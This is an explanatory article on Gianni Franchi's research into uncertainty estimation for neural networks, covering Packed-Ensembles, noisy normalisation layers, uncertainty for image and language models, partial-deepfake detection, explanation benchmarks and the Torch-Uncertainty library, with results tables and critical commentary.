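Franchi's second example was a self-driving car whose network knows road signs, cars and common obstacles. When a wild boar appears at a bend in a country road, the network may recognise neither a tree nor a pedestrian, so the car drives on. The danger here is a missed obstacle rather than a wrong name. The deer and moose in MUAD test a similar case. ENSTA Paris' *Trustworthy AI made in ENSTA at CVPR 2024* (2024) repeats both examples almost word for word.

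Asked for a remedy in 2023, Franchi called ensembles the most promising: run several networks in parallel and check that their answers agree. But training them all, according to the interview, is prohibitively expensive. Franchi also spoke of the disadvantage of small groups at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. He put the acceptance rate at around 20%, and said that groups with much larger resources than his own wrote 60% of the accepted papers. He gave no source for these figures. "You have to be creative," he said. (His CV lists three papers at the following year's conference.)

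Franchi said he sought methods that need little computing power because computers in cars are limited, though a small laboratory has its own reasons to look for such methods. Both of the following methods are meant to provide the benefit of Deep Ensembles without the need to train several full networks.

### Packed-Ensembles

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of channels, each a map of one feature across the image, and produces another stack. Normally each output channel uses every input channel, with a separate small filter for each, so a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. A grouped convolution divides the channels into groups, and each output channel uses only the inputs in its own group. If the groups stay separate through every layer, each one is a small independent network.

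Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, used grouped convolutions to train and run $M$ networks at once. All the members receive the same image, and the average of their softmax outputs is the prediction. Simply dividing up an existing network would leave each member with too few channels, so Laurent and colleagues first multiply the total width by a factor $\alpha$. Each member then has $\alpha/M$ times the original number of channels on both sides of a layer. For a layer with $C_{\text{in}}$ input channels, $C_{\text{out}}$ output channels and filters $s$ pixels wide, the members together have

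$$M\cdot\frac{\alpha C_{\text{in}}}{M}\cdot\frac{\alpha C_{\text{out}}}{M}\cdot s^2=\frac{\alpha^2}{M}\,C_{\text{in}}C_{\text{out}}s^2$$

weights, or $\alpha^2/M$ times the original number. With $M=4$ and $\alpha=2$ this factor is 1. In the example above, each member has 32 channels in and 32 out, which makes 9,216 weights, and the four together have 36,864 again. Four full networks would have 147,456.

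In most of the experiments on small images, Laurent and colleagues also divided each member into two subgroups, which halves the number of weights in a layer. Their packed version of ResNet-50 had 14.6 million weights, compared with 23.5 million for one ordinary ResNet-50 and 94.1 million for four. It needed 1.0 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with 1.3 billion for one ordinary network and 5.2 billion for four. The gain in speed is smaller, because current software runs grouped convolutions less efficiently than it could. Without subgroups, the packed network takes about as long to train and run as a single one.

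An ensemble is useful only if its members differ. Laurent and colleagues found that a single source of randomness, such as the starting weights or the order of the training images, was often enough to make them differ, and that even small irregularities in a graphics card's arithmetic could do so.

### Adding noise to a trained network

Packed-Ensembles still requires training from scratch. Franchi, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *Make Me a BNN*, start from a network that someone has already trained, and change only its normalisation layers. Most modern networks have many of these. Such a layer takes a value $h$, subtracts an average $\hat\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, then multiplies by a learned weight $\gamma$ and adds another, $\beta$. The new version adds random noise:

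$$u=\frac{h-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\,\gamma\,(1+\epsilon)+\beta, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

If the normalised value is 1.5, $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=0.5$, the ordinary layer gives 3.5. The new layer gives 3.8 with $\epsilon=0.1$, and with $\epsilon=-1$ only the 0.5 remains. The network has become Bayesian in the sense that its weight $\gamma(1+\epsilon)$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\gamma$ and standard deviation $|\gamma|$.

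The method is Bayesian in a loose sense. A standard Bayesian network learns a separate mean and spread for each weight, whereas here the spread is always as large as the mean, and every weight outside the normalisation layers has a single value. Franchi and colleagues discuss how one might derive the equivalent Bayesian network but do not use it in practice.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace the normalisation layers of the trained network with noisy ones, keeping the old values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
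2. Retrain only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for a few passes through the data.
3. Repeat this from the same starting point to get three or four copies. Each copy gives extra weight to a different random selection of classes, which discourages the copies from ending up alike.
4. To make a prediction, run each copy several times with fresh noise and average all the answers.

Retraining is quick. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the whole process took 2.0 hours on one graphics card, including 1.7 hours to train the original network, while an ensemble of four took 6.8 hours. The method does not save time in use, because every copy has to run several times for each image. Packed-Ensembles needs only one run, which is an advantage on a car's computer, where Franchi hoped to see such methods used.

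ENSTA Paris said in 2024 that the technique lets people reuse all networks already trained for complex tasks, and gave GPT as an example. The paper tested only image networks. Language models also have normalisation layers, so the method could in principle apply to them, but a result on photographs is little evidence of how well it would work.

### Results

The table below combines all four methods because the two papers give the same figures for single networks and Deep Ensembles on these tests. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and WideResNet is a wider type of network. The AUC again compares known objects with house numbers. Each ensemble has four members, and the figures are averages of five runs.

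| Test | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Single network | 95.1 | 0.031 | 91.9 |
| | Deep Ensembles | 96.0 | 0.008 | 94.7 |
| | Packed-Ensembles | 95.9 | 0.008 | 95.2 |
| | Noisy normalisation | 95.4 | 0.008 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Single network | 78.3 | 0.089 | 77.9 |
| | Deep Ensembles | 80.9 | 0.026 | 80.8 |
| | Packed-Ensembles | 81.2 | 0.020 | 81.7 |
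| | Noisy normalisation | 78.9 | 0.055 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Single network | 80.3 | 0.156 | 64.2 |
| | Deep Ensembles | 82.5 | 0.229 | 67.9 |
| | Packed-Ensembles | 83.9 | 0.089 | 73.2 |
| | Noisy normalisation | 80.4 | 0.055 | 75.0 |

Packed-Ensembles matches or slightly beats Deep Ensembles throughout the table, but it needs a large enough network to divide. With the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 78.2% for Deep Ensembles, and its AUC was 79.8, barely above the single network's 79.5.

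Packed-Ensembles also did less well on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes. Laurent and colleagues used $\alpha=3$, which by the formula gives 2.25 times as many weights as one network. Accuracy rose only from 77.8% for the single network to 77.9%, while Deep Ensembles reached 79.2%. Both ensembles were worse calibrated than the single network. Packed-Ensembles was best at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUC of 88.2 on pictures of textures, against 83.4 for Deep Ensembles and 80.9 for the single network. The last figure is not quite comparable, because Laurent and colleagues scored the ensembles by how much their members disagreed and the single network by its softmax confidence. They also wrote that the method was not ready for safety-critical systems. Franchi was more optimistic in the interview, saying that such networks would be very useful in self-driving cars.

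The noisy networks detected unfamiliar images about as well as Deep Ensembles, or better, but they gained little accuracy. With WideResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 93.7%. On negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes, they scored about the same as a single network and worse than Deep Ensembles in all four CIFAR tests. Franchi and colleagues also report that the copies were less diverse than the members of a deep ensemble, and that results varied more from run to run than a single network's.

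The method did better on MUAD's unfamiliar objects, with an AUC of 91.6, compared with 87.1 for Deep Ensembles and 86.2 for a single network. It also had the highest overlap, at 62.0%, compared with 58.3% and 57.3% respectively.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Franchi's case for ensembles assumes that agreement between networks provides evidence a single network cannot. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues dispute this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). They accept that an ensemble outperforms each of its members, but argue that one larger network can provide the same gains.

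Their argument starts from a way to divide an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. For a prediction with class probabilities $p_i$, let the uncertainty be $U=1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability. Then

$$U(\text{average prediction})=\text{disagreement}+\text{average }U\text{ of the members},$$

where disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes. Take two networks and two classes. If one network gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.5 and 0.5, their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with an average of 0.34. The average prediction, 0.7 and 0.3, has an uncertainty of 0.42. The remaining 0.08 is disagreement.

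Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members helps identify unusual images beyond what the members' own uncertainty already shows. In their ensembles of five networks, disagreement was higher on unusual images overall. But the difference almost disappeared when they compared familiar and unusual images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, so disagreement added little to the warning from the individual networks' uncertainty.

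They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of nearly the same overall performance. The ensemble and the wider network improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected set. In a broader comparison involving 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, ensembles lost about as much accuracy on unusual images as single networks that were equally accurate on ordinary ones.

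The unusual images in these tests showed known classes, either in new photographs or with added blur and fog, so the results are limited evidence about objects from outside the training classes. Abe and colleagues also concede that ensembling is a simple and reliable way to improve a network, and that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

Neither of Franchi's two papers cites the objection, nor does the 2025 tutorial, which still presents ensembles as more robust and better at estimating uncertainty. Abe and colleagues had warned against treating the members of an ensemble as true samples from a Bayesian distribution over networks. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) offers a partial reply, arguing that ensembles do carry out exact Bayesian averaging, provided that one fits the starting assumptions about the weights to the data. That would give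 ensembles a firmer theoretical basis, but it does not settle whether a larger network would perform as well.

The results of Laurent and colleagues allow a rough check, but they are mixed. One WideResNet needs 5.95 billion multiply-adds per image, slightly more than the 5.19 billion for four ResNet-50s. On CIFAR-100, the four smaller networks were a little more accurate, at 80.9% against 80.3%, and far better at detecting house numbers, with an AUC of 80.8 against 64.2. On ImageNet, a single enlarged ResNet-50 was more accurate than four ordinary ones, at 80.2% against 79.2%, and had a lower calibration error, at 0.022 against 0.233. Its name, ResNet-50x4, suggests that it is four times as wide, in which case it would have many more weights than the four together.

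The objection applies less to Packed-Ensembles than to Deep Ensembles, because Packed-Ensembles does not need the resources of a larger network. On CIFAR-100, the packed ResNet-50 had fewer weights than an ordinary ResNet-50 and was nearly three percentage points more accurate. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence, because the packed network had more than twice as many weights as the ordinary one and almost the same accuracy.

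## The move to the French defence AI agency and work on multimodal models

By April 2026, Franchi was a research director at AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency, where he led the Trustworthy AI group. He was also a professor at ENSTA Paris and a representative on the AI user council of Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. IDRIS, the centre that runs Jean Zay, supplied computer time for several of the papers described below.

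Sébastien Lecornu, then minister of the armed forces, announced the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD) at the École polytechnique in March 2024. In the speech (Lecornu, *Ordre du jour*, 2024), he compared the decision with the creation in 1945 of the atomic energy commission, whose technology branch Franchi had worked for in 2018. AMIAD came into being on 1 May 2024 and answers directly to the minister, according to an organisation document from the Ministère des Armées. It oversees and coordinates all the ministry's AI projects, and planned to recruit 300 people by the end of 2026 (Ministère des Armées, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*). AMIAD's slides *Défense et IA* (2024) summarise its mission as putting AI into production, and a longer version adds the aims of greater "operational superiority" and more efficient daily work for the ministry's staff.

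The agency's engineers are at Bruz, near Rennes, and its researchers are at Palaiseau, south of Paris. The Palaiseau research centre opened in March 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025). Franchi's school is also in Palaiseau and also comes under the armed forces ministry. It has been called ENSTA since ENSTA Paris and ENSTA Bretagne merged in January 2025, though Franchi's page still uses the older name. In February 2026 the school and the agency agreed to set up a joint robotics and drone laboratory linking AMIAD's researchers with U2IS, according to Theatrum Belli's *Création d'un laboratoire dédié à l'IA et de la robotique*.

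Franchi has not given a date or a reason for the move. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the group's software library, still listed him only at U2IS in November 2025, so he probably joined AMIAD between then and April 2026. But affiliations can lag behind a change of job, and his contact with the agency seems to have begun earlier. Joseph Hoche began a doctorate in 2025 under Franchi and Michaël Krajecki, whom École polytechnique (2025) had identified as a research director at AMIAD that February.

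The group works on uncertainty, explainable AI, deepfake detection, cybersecurity and attacks on models, including prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a language model's input. Franchi's stated aim is still for models to "know when they don't know" and so avoid confident but wrong decisions. On his page, he lists national security alongside healthcare and self-driving cars as an area where AI has to be reliable, and gives protecting "democratic discourse" as a reason to defend against deepfakes and other attacks. The group's vacant posts are open only to European nationals, which Franchi says is because of the laboratory's security requirements.

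### When the output is a picture

A classifier's highest class probability can serve as its confidence. Text-to-image models usually make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and most give no probability for the result. Comparing the pixels of several generated pictures doesn't tell us much about the model's uncertainty. If one picture of a zebra has black stripes where another has white, their pixels differ greatly, but both show what the user asked for.

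In *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues argued that uncertainty should concern the meaning of the prompt. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when a prompt leaves room for different content. For example, the misspelling "fis" might produce a fish or a fist. Epistemic uncertainty is high when the prompt names something the model doesn't know, such as the face of the former Japanese prime minister Fumio Kishida.

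Their method, PUNC, has three steps:

1. The image model makes one picture from the prompt.
2. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, writes a caption for the picture.
3. A program compares the caption with the prompt.

If $P$ is the set of things in the prompt and $I$ the set of things in the picture, the comparison gives two numbers:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|P\cap I|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|P\cap I|}{|I|}.$$

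Suppose the prompt names a heron, a canal and a barge, and the picture shows only the heron and the canal. Recall is 2/3 and precision is 1. Low recall points to epistemic uncertainty, because the model may not have learned what a barge is. If the prompt names only a heron and the picture also shows a lake, reeds and a sunset, recall is 1 and precision is 1/4. Low precision points to aleatoric uncertainty, because the model had to fill in what the prompt left open.

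Nobody has a list of the things in each text, so Franchi and colleagues approximated the two numbers with existing scores for comparing texts. ROUGE measures how many words the texts share, while BERTScore uses a neural network to compare their meanings. They tested PUNC on four image models, with detailed descriptions of everyday photographs as the normal prompts. The table gives the AUC, which here is the percentage chance that an unusual prompt gets a higher uncertainty than a normal one. The last column shows the best of several methods that compare images.

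| Unusual prompts | Uncertainty | PUNC, ROUGE | PUNC, BERTScore | Best image comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images | Epistemic | 90.8 | 89.3 | 66.3 |
| Remote sensing images | Epistemic | 89.0 | 73.6 | 85.4 |
| Textures | Epistemic | 57.0 | 57.0 | 72.6 |
| Vague prompts | Aleatoric | 100.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| Adversarial prompts | Aleatoric | 66.8 | 66.2 | 54.6 |
| Spelling and grammar errors | Aleatoric | 34.1 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
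| Errors, half the words removed | Aleatoric | 34.1 | 74.1 | 56.0 |

In the tests of epistemic uncertainty, PUNC does best on microscope images and poorly on textures. Franchi and colleagues suggest that the image models may have seen textures in training, in which case the texture prompts would not be unfamiliar. PUNC needs only one picture per prompt, whereas one competing method takes about 50 times as much computation as generating a single picture.

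The perfect score on vague prompts is less impressive than it looks, because these prompts consist only of "An image of" and the name of an object. Such a prompt can match only a few words of a full caption, so its precision will be low whatever the picture shows, and counting the words in the prompt might work as well. ROUGE does worse than guessing on prompts with spelling errors. BERTScore handles these better, but its result hardly changes when half the words are missing, even though the prompt is then much less specific. A user would also have to know in advance which score suits the prompt.

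PUNC also depends on the captioning model. If that model misses the barge in a picture, PUNC counts the omission as the image model's error. In the paper's formula, the captioning model also receives the original prompt, which might lead it to mention a barge that isn't there.

Franchi and colleagues also used the method to examine what an image model has learned to depict. Low uncertainty about a politician's name suggests that the model could make deepfakes of that person, and low uncertainty about Mickey Mouse or Darth Vader suggests that it can copy a protected character.

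### When the output is a sentence

A language model assigns probabilities to its output, one word or piece of a word at a time. These probabilities apply to a particular wording, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose someone shows a vision-language model a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and asks which city it is in. The model answers "Paris" with probability 0.6, "It stands in Paris" with 0.3 and "Las Vegas", which has a replica, with 0.1. The entropy of the three wordings is 0.90. The first two mean the same thing, and adding their probabilities gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for Las Vegas, with an entropy of 0.33. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced this second measure, semantic entropy, in 2023.

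To compute it, one has to decide which answers mean the same. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, point out that the models which make this decision can change their verdict over a small difference in phrasing or an extra correct detail. Their own method, which Franchi co-wrote, avoids sorting the answers into groups:

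1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Use a separate, small language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Put the inner products of all pairs into a table and compute its eigenvalues.
3. Give the eigenvalues to a classifier that has learned from earlier questions how often answers with such a pattern were right.

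With two answers of "Paris" and one of "Las Vegas", and a perfect measure of meaning, the table is

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0. Each eigenvalue above zero is the number of answers that share one meaning. Three answers of "Paris" would give 3, 0 and 0, and three different cities 1, 1 and 1. Real measures of meaning are imperfect. If the two Paris answers had a similarity of 0.9, and each had 0.2 with Las Vegas, the eigenvalues would be about 1.98, 0.92 and 0.10. The pattern is still recognisable, and no one had to choose a threshold for "the same meaning".

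The classifier is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar lists of eigenvalues should get similar predictions. It is closely related to kriging, which Franchi adapted for images in 2018 with Angela Yao, also a co-author here. Like kriging, it gives a variance with each prediction, so it can flag questions for which its estimate is unreliable.

Hoche and colleagues tested the method on small open models, mostly with questions about images. Here, the AUC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. The figures are averages over models and datasets.

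| Method | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wording | 75.1 | 0.133 |
| Semantic entropy | 75.5 | 0.200 |
| Kernel language entropy | 76.5 | 0.206 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier that reads the model's internal states | 76.1 | 0.200 |
| Gaussian process, trained for each model and dataset | 78.8 | 0.115 |
| Gaussian process, trained on several models and datasets together | 76.6 | 0.155 |

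The lead in AUC is modest, and Hoche and colleagues warn against calling differences significant without confidence intervals. The method also benefits from labelled examples, which the first three methods do not need for their scores, though it remained effective with only 200. It needs no access to a model's internals, so it can work with commercial models available only over the internet. In a test on language models and datasets it was not trained on, the shared version had an AUC of 79.6, against 79.5 for kernel language entropy. Although this is a tie, it suggests that the eigenvalue patterns mean much the same from one model to another.

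Wrong answers are harder to detect when a model repeats them every time. If all the answers are identical, the eigenvalues are the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the classifier has to give both cases the same confidence. It can distinguish them only when the wording varies or a few answers differ. In one test, a model repeated the same answer at least ten times for 4,058 pictures, and the classifier gave low confidence to 304 sets of answers that were wrong. Hoche and colleagues say this reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

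### Partly fake videos

Deepfake detectors constantly face out-of-distribution inputs, because they have to recognise videos from generators that did not exist when the detectors were trained. *FakeParts* (2025), another paper Franchi co-authored, is about videos that are mostly real. Only some of the frames may be fake, or only part of the picture, such as a face or an object. The French defence innovation agency partly funded the work, which appeared before Franchi's affiliation changed.

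The collection has more than 81,000 videos, about 44,000 of them partly altered, with labels marking the altered pixels and frames. The alterations include swapped faces, replaced areas (inpainting), scenery added beyond the edges of the picture, invented frames between two real ones, and colour changes. The researchers ran seven detectors on the collection and asked 80 people to judge 20 clips each. For three of the detectors, the table shows the average probability they gave that a video was fake, in per cent; for people, it shows the percentage of "fake" verdicts.

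| Videos | NPR | DeMamba | C2P-CLIP | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generated | 56.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 76.6 |
| Partly altered, all kinds | 10.8 | 17.3 | 40.8 | 70.0 |
| Swapped faces | 0.0 | 26.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| Inpainting | 26.4 | 8.9 | 17.1 | 58.8 |
| Real | 3.8 | 19.1 | 0.4 | 24.2 |

All seven detectors had scored at least 84% on their original tests, and all did far worse here. DeMamba gave real videos a slightly higher average score than partly altered ones, so it was no use for detecting them. C2P-CLIP, however, which builds on a general model trained on images and text, did better on partly altered videos than on fully generated ones, largely because it caught every swapped face.

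People were more reliable than the software, with an overall accuracy of 75.3%. According to the abstract, human accuracy drops by up to 26% on partial fakes, but the average share that people caught fell only from 76.6% to 70.0%. That average includes the colour changes, which people spotted 98.3% of the time, presumably because a strangely coloured animal is easy to notice.

### Explanations that people prefer

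Explaining a network's answer can also help people decide whether to trust it. Some methods draw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the answer. Others list concepts, such as "fur" or "wheels". Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) set out to compare the two using human judgement in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. Rémi Kazmierczak was one of Franchi's doctoral students.

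Twenty-four people rated explanations from 20 methods for 1,000 images, after training that a psychologist helped design. They answered six questions, including whether the explanation matched their own reasons, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand. Five people rated each explanation, producing about 633,000 ratings. Saliency maps did better than lists of concepts on five of the six questions. The exception was the question about how much an explanation changed after a strong disturbance of the image. Kazmierczak and colleagues think such changes are harder to notice in a heat map laid over a picture.

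They then trained a model to predict the ratings, so that researchers could test new methods without recruiting people. On the question about matching one's own reasons, its predictions correlated at about 0.50 with the most common human rating. A single rater's answers correlated at 0.84, though that rater's own vote probably helped decide which rating was most common. On ease of understanding, the correlations were 0.25 for the model and 0.72 for a single rater. The model can therefore predict average ratings only roughly, and is a poor replacement for a study with people.

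People can also like an explanation that is false. When Kazmierczak and colleagues adjusted one saliency method to maximise the predicted rating alone, it began to highlight areas that had played no part in the network's answer and to leave out others that had. They also tried the less extreme approach of picking the best-rated of several explanations for each image. This barely changed faithfulness, a measure of how well an explanation reflects what the network actually used. The score was 0.063, compared with an average of 0.058, and both are very low on a scale where 1 is perfect.

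Work on concepts continued with a January 2026 article by Kazmierczak, Franchi and others on locating concepts in images, which appears in the publication list of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, to which the school belongs. Franchi also co-wrote a survey of anomaly detection with large pretrained models, which followed in February.

### Torch-Uncertainty

Franchi's group also maintains Torch-Uncertainty, a free library for PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build neural networks. The library brings together methods such as Deep Ensembles, MC Dropout and Packed-Ensembles, which had previously been scattered across separate programs, and lets users combine them. It includes 26 performance measures and 27 datasets, including MUAD. It can also save one copy of a network at the point in training when it is most accurate and another when it is best calibrated, since these points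 may differ.

Lafage and colleagues used the library to compare methods on MUAD's street scenes. The figures are averages of three runs, and each ensemble has four members.

| Method | Overlap | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.6 | 0.005 | 81.3 |
| MC Dropout | 68.8 | 0.015 | 83.2 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 71.9 | 0.019 | 82.6 |
| Deep Ensembles | 74.9 | 0.016 | 84.0 |

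Deep Ensembles was the most accurate and the best at detecting unfamiliar objects, but the single network was better calibrated than any of the three alternatives shown. Lafage and colleagues attribute this to the random changes to the training images. Packed-Ensembles was only slightly more accurate than the single network. It had a quarter as many weights as Deep Ensembles, and the researchers suspect that its members were too small.

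Packed-Ensembles did worse on ImageNet with a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Its accuracy was 79.2%, against 80.7% for a single network and 82.2% for Deep Ensembles, and it was also worse than the single network at detecting unfamiliar images. The method had shown little benefit on ImageNet in 2022 either. Franchi and his doctoral student Firas Gabetni have since tried another way to build an efficient ensemble of transformers, by removing some of the units that relate the patches to one another. They and four co-authors published the method at ICLR in 2026.
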